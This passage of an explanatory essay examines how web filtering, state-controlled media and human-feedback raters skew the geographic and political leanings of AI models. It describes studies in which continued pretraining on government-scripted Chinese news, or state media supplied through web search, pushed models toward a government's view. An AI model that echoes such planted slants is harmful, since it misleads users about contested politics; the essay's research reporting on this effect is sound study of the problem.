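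The pages that remain go through quality filters. Blocklists are the crudest. C4, an earlier web collection, excluded any page that contained a word from a list of sexual terms, whatever the context. Quality classifiers, like the one the Olmo team trained, are subtler and score each page by how closely it resembles approved text. Developers have used Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users linked to as the approved text. For FineWeb-Edu, a stricter version of FineWeb, developers used a Meta language model to grade sample pages for educational value, then trained a classifier to predict those grades. Only 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens passed.

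Even a collection built for Somali can still put local news at a disadvantage. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes a Somali collection whose quality filter checks how many of a page's five-character sequences also occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Its developers acknowledge that this marks down news with many Somali proper nouns. Reporting on a port dispute would be affected because it names ministers, districts and companies.

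Finally, software removes near-copies by comparing short fingerprints of each page's wording. If the site has added paragraphs from an international news agency to its report, the software may treat the page as a copy of the agency's story and remove it. Lucy and colleagues tested filters one at a time but did not test this step, so their results cannot show which countries lose most from it.

### How far a filter can shrink a region's share

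A filter can change a region's share of the data considerably if it passes that region's pages at a different rate from other pages. In a hypothetical set of one million pages, 40,000, or 4 per cent, come from one region. If the filter passes 10 per cent of these pages and 30 per cent of the rest, 4,000 pages from the region and 288,000 others remain, so the region's share falls to about 1.4 per cent. In general, if a region's initial share is s, its pass rate is p and the pass rate elsewhere is q, its share after filtering is sp ÷ (sp + (1 − s)q).

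Measured gaps can be much smaller than this. Lucy and colleagues tested simple rules from DeepMind's Gopher model, which remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols. The rules removed 30 per cent of pages from Southern Asia and 26 per cent from Northern America. With pass rates of 70 and 74 per cent, the example region's share would fall only from 4 per cent to 3.8 per cent. No part of sub-Saharan Africa was among the five regions that lost most, and Central Asia was among the five that lost least.

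A stricter filter can put a lower-scoring region at a greater disadvantage, even when the difference in scores is the same. Suppose that scores in two regions follow bell curves of the same width, but one region's average is 0.3 of a standard deviation lower. A filter that keeps 70 per cent of pages from the higher-scoring region keeps about 59 per cent from the other. A filter that keeps only 10 per cent from the higher-scoring region keeps less than 6 per cent from the other, which is a much larger proportional gap. FineWeb-Edu, which kept about a twelfth of FineWeb, is closer to the second case.

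The best-known evidence that classifiers favour privileged writers comes from the United States. In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues ran a copy of GPT-3's quality classifier on articles from high-school newspapers, and it gave higher scores to those from wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, relies on that study and *AboutMe* for its account of whom the filters exclude. Lucy and colleagues found no significant relationship between a country's GDP and its filter scores, so the pattern between rich and poor American districts may not hold between rich and poor countries. A page's topic often mattered more than its region. Several classifiers gave higher scores to news sites, and many filters gave low scores to online shops and product catalogues, which make up a large part of the English-language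 web in Eastern Asia.

Classifiers trained on English also score sites in other languages unreliably, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Ostendorff found that the classifier behind the DCLM dataset gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005. One of the classifiers behind Nvidia's Nemotron-CC dataset gave non-English sites a lower score than English ones, 0.37 compared with 0.49. A high score from the DCLM classifier does not help a Somali site if the language filter has already removed it.

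*Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes an Arabic training set for which a language model graded web pages. The model tended to give the same pages lower scores when its instructions were written in Arabic. The paper also shows why developers keep filtering. Of the two classifiers it compares, the stricter one left 136.9 billion words and the other 170.6 billion, yet the smaller set produced the more accurate model, so filtering out less would not automatically serve Arabic speakers better.

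A more promising remedy is to judge each language by its own standards. *propella-1* (2026) compared six European languages in FineWeb-2 and concluded that a single quality threshold may be too strict for some and too lenient for others. Developers have begun to train separate classifiers for different languages. FineWeb2-HQ did so for 20 languages and improved the resulting models, according to *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026). Those 20 are a small fraction of the hundreds of languages in FineWeb-2.

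Blocklists can also remove innocent sentences about a group of people. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters on English sentences from Common Crawl that mentioned gender or regional origin. Among the sentences about Central Americans that at least one filter flagged, the list of sexual terms used for C4 flagged 99.3 per cent, while a toxicity classifier flagged 8.1 per cent. These rates do not measure how much of all writing about Central Americans each filter would remove, because they exclude sentences that no filter flagged.

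Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 per cent of those that a filter had flagged. This suggests that the filters are often wrong, but the error rate in ordinary text could be lower because the researchers had picked many sentences on which the systems disagreed.

### Text from a country and text about it

The sentences in that audit were about Central Americans but not necessarily written by them. Studies of training data often blur the difference between text about a place and text from it. A Canadian's travel blog about Mombasa is text about Kenya, while a Kenyan accountant's English-language page on tax law is text from Kenya, even if it never mentions the country. If critics are right that models lack Southern perspectives, the amount of text from a country is the better measure, but it is harder to count.

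*FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) tried to match all 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2 to countries, using clues in their web addresses such as a .ke ending or a language code. This worked for only 25.6 per cent of documents. Among these, the amount of text differed between world regions by a factor of more than a hundred. The largest combination of language and country was British English, with 1.33 billion documents. Chichewa, the national language of Malawi, had 546 documents labelled as Malawian.

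These labels are rough. British English probably comes first because so many American sites use .com, which doesn't indicate a country. Even the labels with the highest confidence matched the page's declared country only 41 per cent of the time. Al Ghussin and colleagues therefore advise against treating a label as the author's location. The difference between 546 documents and more than a billion is too large for such errors to explain, but smaller differences between countries may mean little.

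A label also does not guarantee a variety of local voices. In 34 per cent of the language-and-country combinations that the team studied closely, a single website supplied more than half of the documents. In 83 combinations, one website supplied all of them, typically a multilingual portal or a site that mass-produces machine translations. Such pages can add to a country's total even if no one there wrote them. Where a government scripts much of the news, even locally written text may mainly carry the official view.

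An earlier version of the analysis used only a sample of the English documents, and the whole Caribbean seemed to be missing. The gap disappeared when the team included all the English text. Treating English text as Northern and text in other languages as Southern would similarly overlook Southern text from Jamaica, and probably from Nigeria and India.

Researchers studying datasets of images and captions have mostly counted references to countries in the captions. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, analysed English captions for 20 common subjects, such as houses, roads and wedding dresses, in three large datasets. Among captions that named or implied a place, 48 per cent referred to the United States, Britain or Canada, 3.8 per cent to Africa and 1.8 per cent to South America. Countries with larger economies tended to have larger shares, with a rank correlation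 of 0.82 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched perfectly). The shares varied greatly by language, with South America accounting for 26.4 per cent of the Spanish captions in one of the datasets. More than half of all captions gave no location, so the true distribution could be different.

Other counts agree on the broad pattern but not on the details. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) ranks the United States first in four datasets, with 14 to 21 per cent of the captions that could be linked to a place. In a fifth, CC12M, Iceland comes first with 10.2 per cent, probably because of repeated content or the way the data were collected. Basu and colleagues used another method on the same dataset and found the United States and Britain in front. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), China is named most often in captions, but the United States leads among images that show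 people. This may be partly because a search for country names does not distinguish a photograph of a Chinese street from an advertisement for goods made in China.

The clearest figure on where data come from is in a 2024 audit of text, speech and video collections by Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a group that traces the origins of AI datasets. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) reports their finding that data originating in South America made up less than 0.2 per cent on average, with no sign of improvement in recent years. That is far below the continent's 1.8 per cent share of English captions, although the two studies cover different material. If the same gap holds for Africa, it would fit McKenna and Tshuma's complaint that African lives enter the training text mostly through other people's descriptions.

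### What companies buy and what they keep secret

Companies also pay for text that is not freely available. OpenAI announced agreements with the Associated Press and Germany's Axel Springer in 2023, and with Le Monde, the Spanish group Prisa, the Financial Times and News Corp in 2024. All six are based in the United States or Europe, although Prisa's newspaper El País has many readers in Latin America. The motive may be commercial rather than political, since a large publisher offers a long, well-edited archive in a single contract and can afford to sue over unlicensed use. A newspaper in Lusaka may have neither advantage, even if it covers Zambia better.

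The effect of these purchases on a model is hard to judge because companies do not publish how much weight licensed articles receive in training. Some agreements mainly allow a chatbot to quote and link to current news, which can change which newspapers a user sees without changing what the model learned in pretraining.

The secrecy extends to ordinary web text. In 2020, OpenAI reported that about 93 per cent of GPT-3's training text was in English. Kerche, Zook and Graham still rely on that figure in *The silicon gaze* (2026). English accounts for only about half of the world's web addresses, so the higher share in GPT-3 suggests that the imbalance came partly from how OpenAI selected text, as well as from the web itself. *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that developers of commercial models have since stopped disclosing the mix of languages, and infers from weaker results in other languages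 that English still dominates. The inference is reasonable, but researchers who deduce the contents of a model's training data from its poor performance cannot then use that deduction to explain the performance without circular reasoning.

### Does scarcity cause the bias?

On this point, critics are most likely to cite the audit of GPT-4o mini by Kerche and colleagues. Between March and May 2025, Kerche and colleagues ran paired comparisons covering 197 countries and 311 subjects, from bread to intelligence. A typical question was "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" They asked about each pair twice, with the order reversed. A place gained a point if the model chose it both times, lost a point if the model rejected it both times, and scored zero otherwise. About 16 per cent of the comparisons between countries ended in ties or refusals, most often on insulting subjects such as which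 people are uglier.

When asked where people are smarter, the model placed all high-income countries in the top group, along with China and India, and most African countries at the bottom. It ranked France first for bread and for artistic people. Kerche and colleagues attribute such results partly to "availability bias", meaning that the model ranks places higher when they have plenty of accessible text, especially in English. As evidence, they note that very small countries, Brunei and the Marshall Islands, came last in the bread and art rankings.

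Other results fit this explanation badly. Iran came first for poetry, although Kerche and colleagues believe that the model saw little Persian text, and Nigeria ranked high for music. North Korea, which English-language media do cover, came last for "vibes". The researchers propose four further biases to explain these cases. The model may repeat common word associations, average many sources into one simple impression, recycle stereotypes, or substitute something measurable, such as venture capital, for something vague, such as entrepreneurial spirit. All four depend more on what the text says about a place than on how much text there is. Adding more text of the same kind could strengthen them.

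Kerche and colleagues had no access to GPT-4o mini's training data, and they describe their discussion as "interpretive rather than statistically measured". The University of Oxford was less careful when it announced the paper in *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026), writing that the answers mirror biases in the data. The audit is good evidence of how this model ranked places when it had to choose, but it does not separate the effect of training text from that of post-training, which the researchers suspect caused the refusals.

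Tests of factual knowledge give slightly more direct evidence of what training data contain, because a model can hardly recall facts that were missing from its data. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* describes two such tests. In WorldBench, models made far more errors on economic statistics for poorer countries. In TiEBe, they recalled events in the United States much better than events in Brazil or France. Scarce data are a likely cause of both gaps, as the paper argues, but neither test measured how much text about each country was in the models' training data. The French result also suggests that part of the TiEBe gap is between the United States and all other countries, rather than between North and South.

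*Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (Hung, 2026) makes a stronger claim, though its evidence is weaker. Hung asked Llama-3 8B, a small model from Meta, for eight statistics on AI in each of 213 countries and territories, such as the number of patents or the size of the AI workforce. Of the 1,704 answers, 11.4 per cent gave a number or fact, 44 per cent stated that the model had no data, and most of the rest did not address the question directly. Of the 30 countries and territories with the most refusals, more were in Sub-Saharan Africa than in any other region, which Hung interprets as a lack of knowledge about the Global South.

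The main problem is that Hung asked for figures from 2025, and Meta released the model in April 2024. "I don't know" was therefore the right answer, and a number was probably an invention. Hung did not check the numbers the model gave. The 20 places for which it most often gave a number include Laos, Madagascar and Angola but not the United States or China. Angola is also on the list of places for which it most often refused to answer. With eight questions per country, a single answer moves a country's rate by 12.5 percentage points. Hung acknowledges most of these limits and calls the audit, done in a two-day hackathon, a pilot. It cannot establish a North–South gap in the model's knowledge or the cause of one.

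Bias is easy to see in generated images. In *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators*, Ghosh, Gautam and colleagues (2025) asked Stable Diffusion for people from 16 countries doing everyday things such as cooking, hiking or playing tennis. They generated 25 images for each prompt and scored their similarity to images of a "person from" the same country with no activity specified. A high score meant that the person looked much the same whatever they were doing. The average was 0.74 for 13 countries in the Global South and 0.40 for the United States, Britain and Australia. The images showed Egyptians cooking in pharaohs' headcloths and Mexicans wearing sombreros at work. Papua New Guinea had the highest score, 0.88, and its images showed shirtless people in face paint in nearly every setting.

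Ghosh and colleagues found the same pattern within rich countries. When they added the word "Indigenous" to prompts about Americans, the people appeared in feathered headgear, even when the prompt asked for caps. A national shortage of pictures cannot be the reason there, because the United States has more captions than almost any other country. There may be too few everyday photographs of Indigenous Americans, or people may mention ethnicity or nationality in a caption mainly when the picture shows traditional dress. An Egyptian's photograph of dinner at home is unlikely to have the caption "Egyptian person cooking", so the generator may learn the word "Egyptian" from pictures of costumes and monuments. Collecting more pictures would not necessarily solve such a labelling problem.

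Basu and colleagues compared a model's output with its own training images. They asked Stable Diffusion v1.3, an early version trained on the LAION collection, for pictures such as "photo of a car in India", and compared the results with real LAION images that had similarly short captions. The real images were 2.7 times as varied on average. Across continents, the generated pictures looked fairly realistic but covered almost none of the range in the originals. For India, the generator tended to produce old, battered cars, although the training images showed many kinds. The problem was much less noticeable for the United States.

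In this case, the model did not reproduce the variety in its training data. The number of images still has some effect, since countries with more images tended to have more varied ones, but the relationship was only moderate. Norway had more images than Mexico but less variety, because so many of them showed mountains and bridges. Newer generators may do better. Researchers could test how much more data would help by training the same model with and without extra photographs from India and checking whether the battered cars remain.

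## State-controlled media in training data

In one of six linked studies in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature* in May, researchers trained a model on extra news articles that a government had scripted. Waight and colleagues argue that governments that control their own press also influence chatbots made abroad, without regulating the companies that make them, because those companies train on whatever text they find on the web. If they are right, lack of text is only part of the problem, because in some languages much of the political text that does reach a model repeats the government's view.

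### Why government text is plentiful

Governments want people to read their news, so they seldom charge for it. Many independent newspapers need the income, so they put articles behind paywalls, block crawlers or sue AI companies. Suppose a state publishes 20 of every 100 articles about its parliament, and independent papers publish the other 80. If crawlers lose access to 60 of those 80, the state's share of the usable text rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

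Censorship also biases training data towards the state's views. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers filter state propaganda out of Russian-language text. They point to Russia's 2023 expansion of its restrictions on "LGBT propaganda", which in effect made it a crime to contradict the state's position in public. Russian web pages on the subject therefore lean towards that position, regardless of public opinion.

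Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2 for the websites of state and public media, and labelled each outlet as state-controlled or editorially independent. State-controlled outlets supplied 39 per cent of the English pages from these websites in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. Their share first jumped in 2016, when the number of their pages more than doubled. It jumped again in 2024, when the number of pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold, a fall that Li and colleagues attribute to publishers opting out of web crawlers.

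The 93 per cent is a share of state and public media, not of all news, and these outlets together supplied only 0.19 per cent of English pages in 2025. The figure also depends on which year's labels are used. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 labels to every year, and the label for the American agency behind Voice of America changed from independent to controlled in 2025. With the 2022 labels, the share rises from 33 to 82 per cent.

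State and public media supplied a much larger share of pages in languages with little other text. Their share was 17.8 per cent in Uyghur, 8.3 per cent in Turkmen and 6.8 per cent in Khmer, the language of Cambodia.

### Scripted news in Chinese

Waight and colleagues studied China in most detail because its government intervenes in the news in ways that researchers can trace. They define state-coordinated media as news that the state has scripted or curated. Their collection contains 530,694 newspaper articles that an earlier project had traced to central government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches users Xi Jinping Thought.

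They compared this collection with 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl. They scored each pair of documents from 0 to 1 on how many five-word sequences the two shared, and counted 0.2 or more as a match. Research assistants read a sample of pairs just above this threshold and judged that at least 85.6 per cent involved copying. In total, 3.1 million of the CulturaX documents matched, or 1.64 per cent. The rate ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, and was close to the overall rate among documents about football or the weather.

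Most of these documents share passages with state-coordinated articles rather than reprinting them, and only 12 per cent come from a known government or news site. Official wording has spread across the Chinese web, including to commercial sites. This helps explain why Li and colleagues, who counted websites instead of matching text, traced only 0.2 per cent of Chinese pages to state outlets. It also means a developer who blocked the best-known state sites would miss most of the material.

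The matched documents outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to 1, but this widely repeated figure compares passages found anywhere on the web with pages from a single site. When the team searched for Wikipedia's text in the same way, the ratio was about 12 to 1.

Companies do not disclose what commercial models train on, so the second study tested what the models had memorised. The team picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media, gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each, and checked whether they produced nearly the same ending. The models did so for between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as often as for common phrases from other Chinese web pages. Although official language is formulaic, the openings of the state phrases had more possible endings in CulturaX than those of the ordinary phrases, which should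 have made them harder to guess. The models had therefore probably seen the text, but this does not mean that they adopted its views.

### Adding scripted articles to a model

The third study tested whether such text changes a model's answers. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, a Meta model pretrained on very little Chinese, and made three versions of it by continuing its pretraining on different text. They trained the first on scripted articles, the second on unscripted articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length, and the third on ordinary Chinese web pages from which they had removed state-coordinated text. They then gave all three versions and the original model the same short post-training in English and asked each one, in Chinese, 144 questions about China. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer from the three versions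 was more favourable to China's government than the original model's answer.

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave a more favourable answer than the original almost 80 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time if the extra text had made no difference. The versions trained on unscripted news and web pages also became more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the version trained on 64,000 web pages said that it is. The version trained on unscripted news called the political system a hybrid, while the one trained on scripted news called China "a democratic country". The effect was strongest in Chinese and carried over most to Japanese, which shares many characters with Chinese.

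This is stronger causal evidence than the studies of scarce data provide, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in a commercial model. One of Nature's referees objected that companies mix government text with a vast range of other material, whereas the extra training in this experiment used almost nothing else. Waight and colleagues replied that no outsider can reproduce commercial training, and they describe the result as a plausible mechanism. They also note that text used late in training probably influences a model more, and the scripted news was added at that stage. Llama 2 had also been trained on little other Chinese text that could counteract it.

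The result held for a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. Translating the post-training examples into Chinese, however, made the effect smaller. The experiment used only 6,706 of these examples, far fewer than a company would use, so it does not rule out the rival finding that post-training itself creates much of the slant.

### The same question in two languages

If Chinese text carries the state's view, commercial models should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, the team asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could not tell which language each had come from. For questions about China, the assistants found the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. For other questions, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance. When language models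 judged the answers instead, the rate for China ranged from 68.8 per cent with Claude 3 Sonnet to 88.2 per cent with the larger Claude 3 Opus.

The fifth study found the same pattern with questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party that real users had asked ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Almost half of a sample of political requests to ChatGPT in Chinese were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document, so a slant in the answers can reach people who never asked the chatbot for an opinion.

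Factors other than language also influence a model's answers. DeepSeek-R1, whose maker is subject to Chinese rules on chatbots, gave a more favourable answer about China than GPT-4o on 99 per cent of the prompts, even when both models answered in the same language.

The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its main national language. The team asked about 134 questions on each country, its institutions and its leaders, in English and in that language. Most Vietnamese text comes from Vietnam, so the government's control of the press affects most of the Vietnamese text used to train a model, whereas no single government has that much influence over Spanish text. The lower a country scored on the World Press Freedom Index, the more the local-language answers tended to favour its government compared with the English ones. In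 the countries with the freest press, answers in the two languages were similar, or the local-language answers were slightly more critical.

### Other explanations

These countries differ in more than press freedom. The ten with the lowest ratings, from Turkmenistan to Indonesia, are all in Asia if Türkiye is counted there, and the six with the highest are all Nordic or Baltic. The two groups also differ in wealth and in how much text they have online. A model that writes Turkmen badly might produce bland, positive answers about any country.

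Waight and colleagues checked for this by asking about the United States and China in the same 37 languages. The pattern largely disappeared, although answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom leaned somewhat towards China. Results were similar with other measures of media freedom and with Spanish or Chinese replacing English as the comparison language, except for Claude 3 Sonnet when that language was Chinese. The differences were much smaller for questions about named leaders, especially in Claude's answers.

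Patriotism is harder to rule out. Even without state instruction, people may write more kindly about their own country than foreigners do. In the Llama experiment, even ordinary Chinese web pages made the model more favourable to China's government. Waight and colleagues accept that each of their results has other, possibly more benign explanations, but argue that state control best explains all six. Patriotism could explain the cross-national result only if it were stronger in Vietnamese writing than in Norwegian. That is possible, but censorship is a likely reason for such a difference.

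A government can tilt the training text by planting articles or by deterring criticism, and the cross-national study cannot separate the two effects. The remedy depends on which matters more, because a filter can remove planted articles but cannot supply criticism that people were afraid to publish. A government can do either without having language models in mind. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence the models in the past, but predicts that they will try in future.

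The paper's commercial models were out of date by the time it appeared, so the team's online *Cross-National Audit* repeats the 37-country study with nine newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For seven of these, a panel of six models from several companies acts as judge, which reduces the risk that one judge's bias determines the result. The link with press freedom remains. Unlike the original study, the audit excludes questions that a model refused to answer. This has little effect on the score of GPT-5.5, which refused 2.5 per cent, but DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6 per cent, and its score may be based on the less sensitive questions.

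The team repeated the memory test and the comparison of Chinese with English on newer models, but not the pretraining experiment. The pattern across languages persists in the newer models, but the direct evidence that state text causes it still comes from two small Llama models. State control probably explains part of the pattern in commercial models, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much.

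### A Southern government's view

About 14 of the 37 countries belong to the Global South. The 70 per cent rule leaves out most places that use English, Spanish, French or Arabic. South Africa is the only African country in the study, included because of Afrikaans, the first language of a small minority of South Africans. Brazil and Haiti are the only countries from Latin America and the Caribbean. The results therefore provide no direct evidence about Nigeria, Kenya, Egypt or Mexico.

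In those countries, a model may be more likely to pick up another country's view than the local government's. Many rival governments publish in Arabic, for example. State and public media supplied 5.3 per cent of the Arabic pages that Li and colleagues examined, mostly from controlled outlets. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates each supplied more than twice as many non-English pages as Egypt, the most populous Arab country. A chatbot that answers a user in Cairo may therefore have been trained on more Gulf state news than Egyptian state news.

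Governments can also reach users through chatbots that search the web before answering. When Li and colleagues gave models articles from a country's state media to consult on a territorial dispute, the answers moved towards that country's claim. The effect was strongest for articles in English, which governments write mainly for foreigners.

Where the language pattern holds, it complicates the complaint that models ignore Southern perspectives. Someone in Hanoi who asks about Vietnam's political system in Vietnamese will tend to get an answer closer to the government's view than a neighbour who asks in English. People who read English well therefore have access to a more critical account than compatriots who do not. The public may agree with neither account, but the study included no opinion surveys to test this.

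Adding more local text to remedy scarcity could make this problem worse. A developer who collects every available page in Turkmen or Khmer will also collect a lot of government news. To represent the public as well, the developer would have to look for sources that the state does not control, which in Turkmenistan may come mostly from exiles or foreign broadcasters.

### The institutions behind English

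flyingpenguin's *State media control influences LLMs*, a critical blog post, objects that the criteria applied to Chinese propaganda fit American narratives in English-language sources equally well. The objection exposes a real limit of the method. A comparison between two languages shows that the answers differ but not which is closer to the truth. If English text is unfair to Vietnam, a fair answer in Vietnamese will look like a pro-government slant. Using Spanish as the comparison language helps only if Spanish text doesn't share the same unfairness.

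Western governments also fund much of the state media in English. The United States is the largest source in the data Li and colleagues collected, with 15.7 million pages to Russia's 8.3 million, and Australia, Britain and Canada come next. The two systems are not equivalent, however. American and British publishers can and constantly do contradict their governments, so a model trained on English is trained on criticism of the official account as well as the account itself. But a free press can share national assumptions about which countries matter and why.

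Western broadcasters publish in Southern languages too. State and public media supplied 7 per cent of pages in Hausa, which is spoken mainly in Nigeria and Niger, and almost all of these came from outlets labelled independent. Many probably came from foreign services such as the BBC's. In Uyghur, more than half of the state media pages came from outlets labelled controlled, but that label covers both Chinese state media and Radio Free Asia, which the American government funds. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, an audit of chatbots' answers about Iran in Persian, separates outlets more clearly by recording who funds each website that a chatbot cites. It lists BBC Persian as British-funded and aimed at exiles, separately from Iranian state outlets. Researchers could label training text in the same way.

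The clearest sign of Western influence comes from a smaller test by Waight and colleagues, on vaccine schedules rather than propaganda. They asked GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus at what age children should receive particular vaccine doses, using the main languages of 59 countries. The models gave the age in the American schedule 65 to 78 per cent of the time. Many countries recommend the same ages, but where national advice differed, the models still gave the American age 51 to 69 per cent of the time. They were more likely to give the correct national age when a larger share of the language's speakers lived in that country. For GPT-4o, the estimated rate rose from 8 per cent for countries with 60 per cent of the speakers to about 17 per cent for those with 98 per cent.

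The questions did not name a country, so the models could infer one only from the language. Stating the country might well have improved the answers, but a parent in Tanzania who asks in Swahili may not think to do so. American health authorities had this influence without censoring or scripting anything, and it could matter more to that parent than a flattering description of parliament.

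## Human feedback and the developer's country

A government that dictates what its newspapers print can influence a foreign model only through the model's training data. The developer can shape the model more directly in post-training, because its staff choose the example answers, the people who judge new answers and the instructions those people follow. Post-training could therefore make a model favour its developer's country even if the training text were balanced.

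### How a preference becomes a behaviour

A reward model learns from raters' choices between two answers to the same request, A and B, and gives each answer a score, r. Most use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, as Elle explains in *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025):

P(A over B) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A and B have the same score, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If A scores one point more, its chance rises to 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

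The developer then has the chat model write answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This alone can produce strange text that happens to score well, so the developer also penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the ideal result of this training. The odds of answer A over answer B after training equal the odds before training multiplied by exp((rA − rB) ÷ λ), where rA and rB are the answers' reward scores and λ is the weight of the penalty.

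Suppose that 90 per cent of the judgments come from a pool of raters who prefer answer A to answer B 80 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent from a pool who prefer A 30 per cent of the time. A then wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75 per cent of comparisons. The judgments are not labelled by pool, so the reward model learns a single gap of ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25), or 1.10. If λ is 0.5 and the language model begins at even odds, its odds of giving A rise to exp(1.10 ÷ 0.5), or 9 to 1. It therefore gives A 90 per cent of the time, although only 75 per cent of the judgments favoured A and most of those from the smaller pool favoured B.

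With two pools of raters of equal size, A would win 55 per cent of comparisons and the model would give it about 60 per cent of the time. The result in this example depends heavily on the mix of raters and on the model's starting point. A model that began at 9 to 1 against A would end at even odds after the original training.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chat model directly on the pairs of answers, using the same formula for preferences.

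### Who the raters are

Little is publicly known about raters. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) notes that OpenAI described the raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, as mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia. Most creators of human-written preference datasets since then have not reported who their raters were. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) finds the same lack of information. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Anthropic's raters as largely white crowd workers. It also notes that ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which they prefer, so ordinary users may be raters too.

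Public datasets show how hard it is to recruit widely. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) collected judgments from people in 75 countries, but more than 40 per cent of them came from the United States or Britain, according to *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026). *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) used PRISM to tune reward models for each of seven countries that had supplied many judgments, of which only Chile, Mexico and South Africa are in the Global South. Agarwal and colleagues wanted evaluators in Malaysia and Zimbabwe for their own study, but the recruitment platform Prolific had too few people there.

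Raters in different regions can prefer different models. In PRISM, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, while Llama 7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. The topic of conversation also changed the rankings, so regional differences do not necessarily come from differences in values.

For many models, the rater is another AI model rather than a person. Of the four chat models that Ryan and colleagues studied most closely, three learned from preferences supplied by GPT-4. A developer in Jakarta that uses such data imports the preferences of an American company's model, whatever the nationality of the developer's staff.

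### Kenyan workers, Californian guidelines

Companies can hire raters in Kenya, India or the Philippines without adopting the views of people there, because the raters are paid to apply guidelines. Suppose a company in California writes guidelines that settle 80 per cent of comparisons in favour of answer A and leave the rest to the rater. Kenyan raters who would choose A 30 per cent of the time without guidelines will now choose it in 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 86 per cent of comparisons. American raters who would choose it 80 per cent of the time without guidelines will now choose it in 96 per cent. The guidelines reduce the gap between the two groups from 50 percentage points to 10.

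These figures are invented, and the real effect depends on how much the guidelines leave to raters' judgment. A rule against false medical claims leaves little room for a rater's own culture to matter, but an instruction to prefer the more "respectful" answer leaves a lot. Raters also have a reason to guess what the company wants if it checks their choices against reference answers. Where raters work is therefore weak evidence of whose preferences a model has learned.

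Raters' judgments depend on the instructions they receive. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), a study in English and German, gave participants definitions of qualities such as toxicity and helpfulness so that everyone would understand them in the same way. This makes the ratings easier to compare but discourages participants from applying a local idea of what is toxic. Agarwal and colleagues instead asked evaluators which answer was more typical of values commonly held in their country. An Indian rater could reasonably choose one answer as more typical of India and the other as more helpful.

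Even raters with complete freedom can choose only among the answers they see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta, gives the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model offers only secular answers, this difference in preference cannot show up in the raters' choices.

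To see how common this problem is, the Meta team surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers written to express different values, and their preferences varied widely within every country. The team then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, nearly all the models' answers leaned towards secular values and individual self-expression, which covered only 41 per cent of people's preferences. By default, a set of four answers included one with traditional values just 15 per cent of the time on average. This rose to 60 per cent when the researchers asked a model for four answers representing diverse values. Hiring more raters in Brazil or India would therefore achieve little unless the developer also varied the answers they judge.

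### What reward models favour

The best-known example of national bias in a reward model comes from Ryan and colleagues. They took 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model for the chatbot Starling score answers naming each of 181 countries. On average, it scored the United States above every other country except Morocco. Its ranking closely matched American adults' opinions of countries in Gallup polls, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023.

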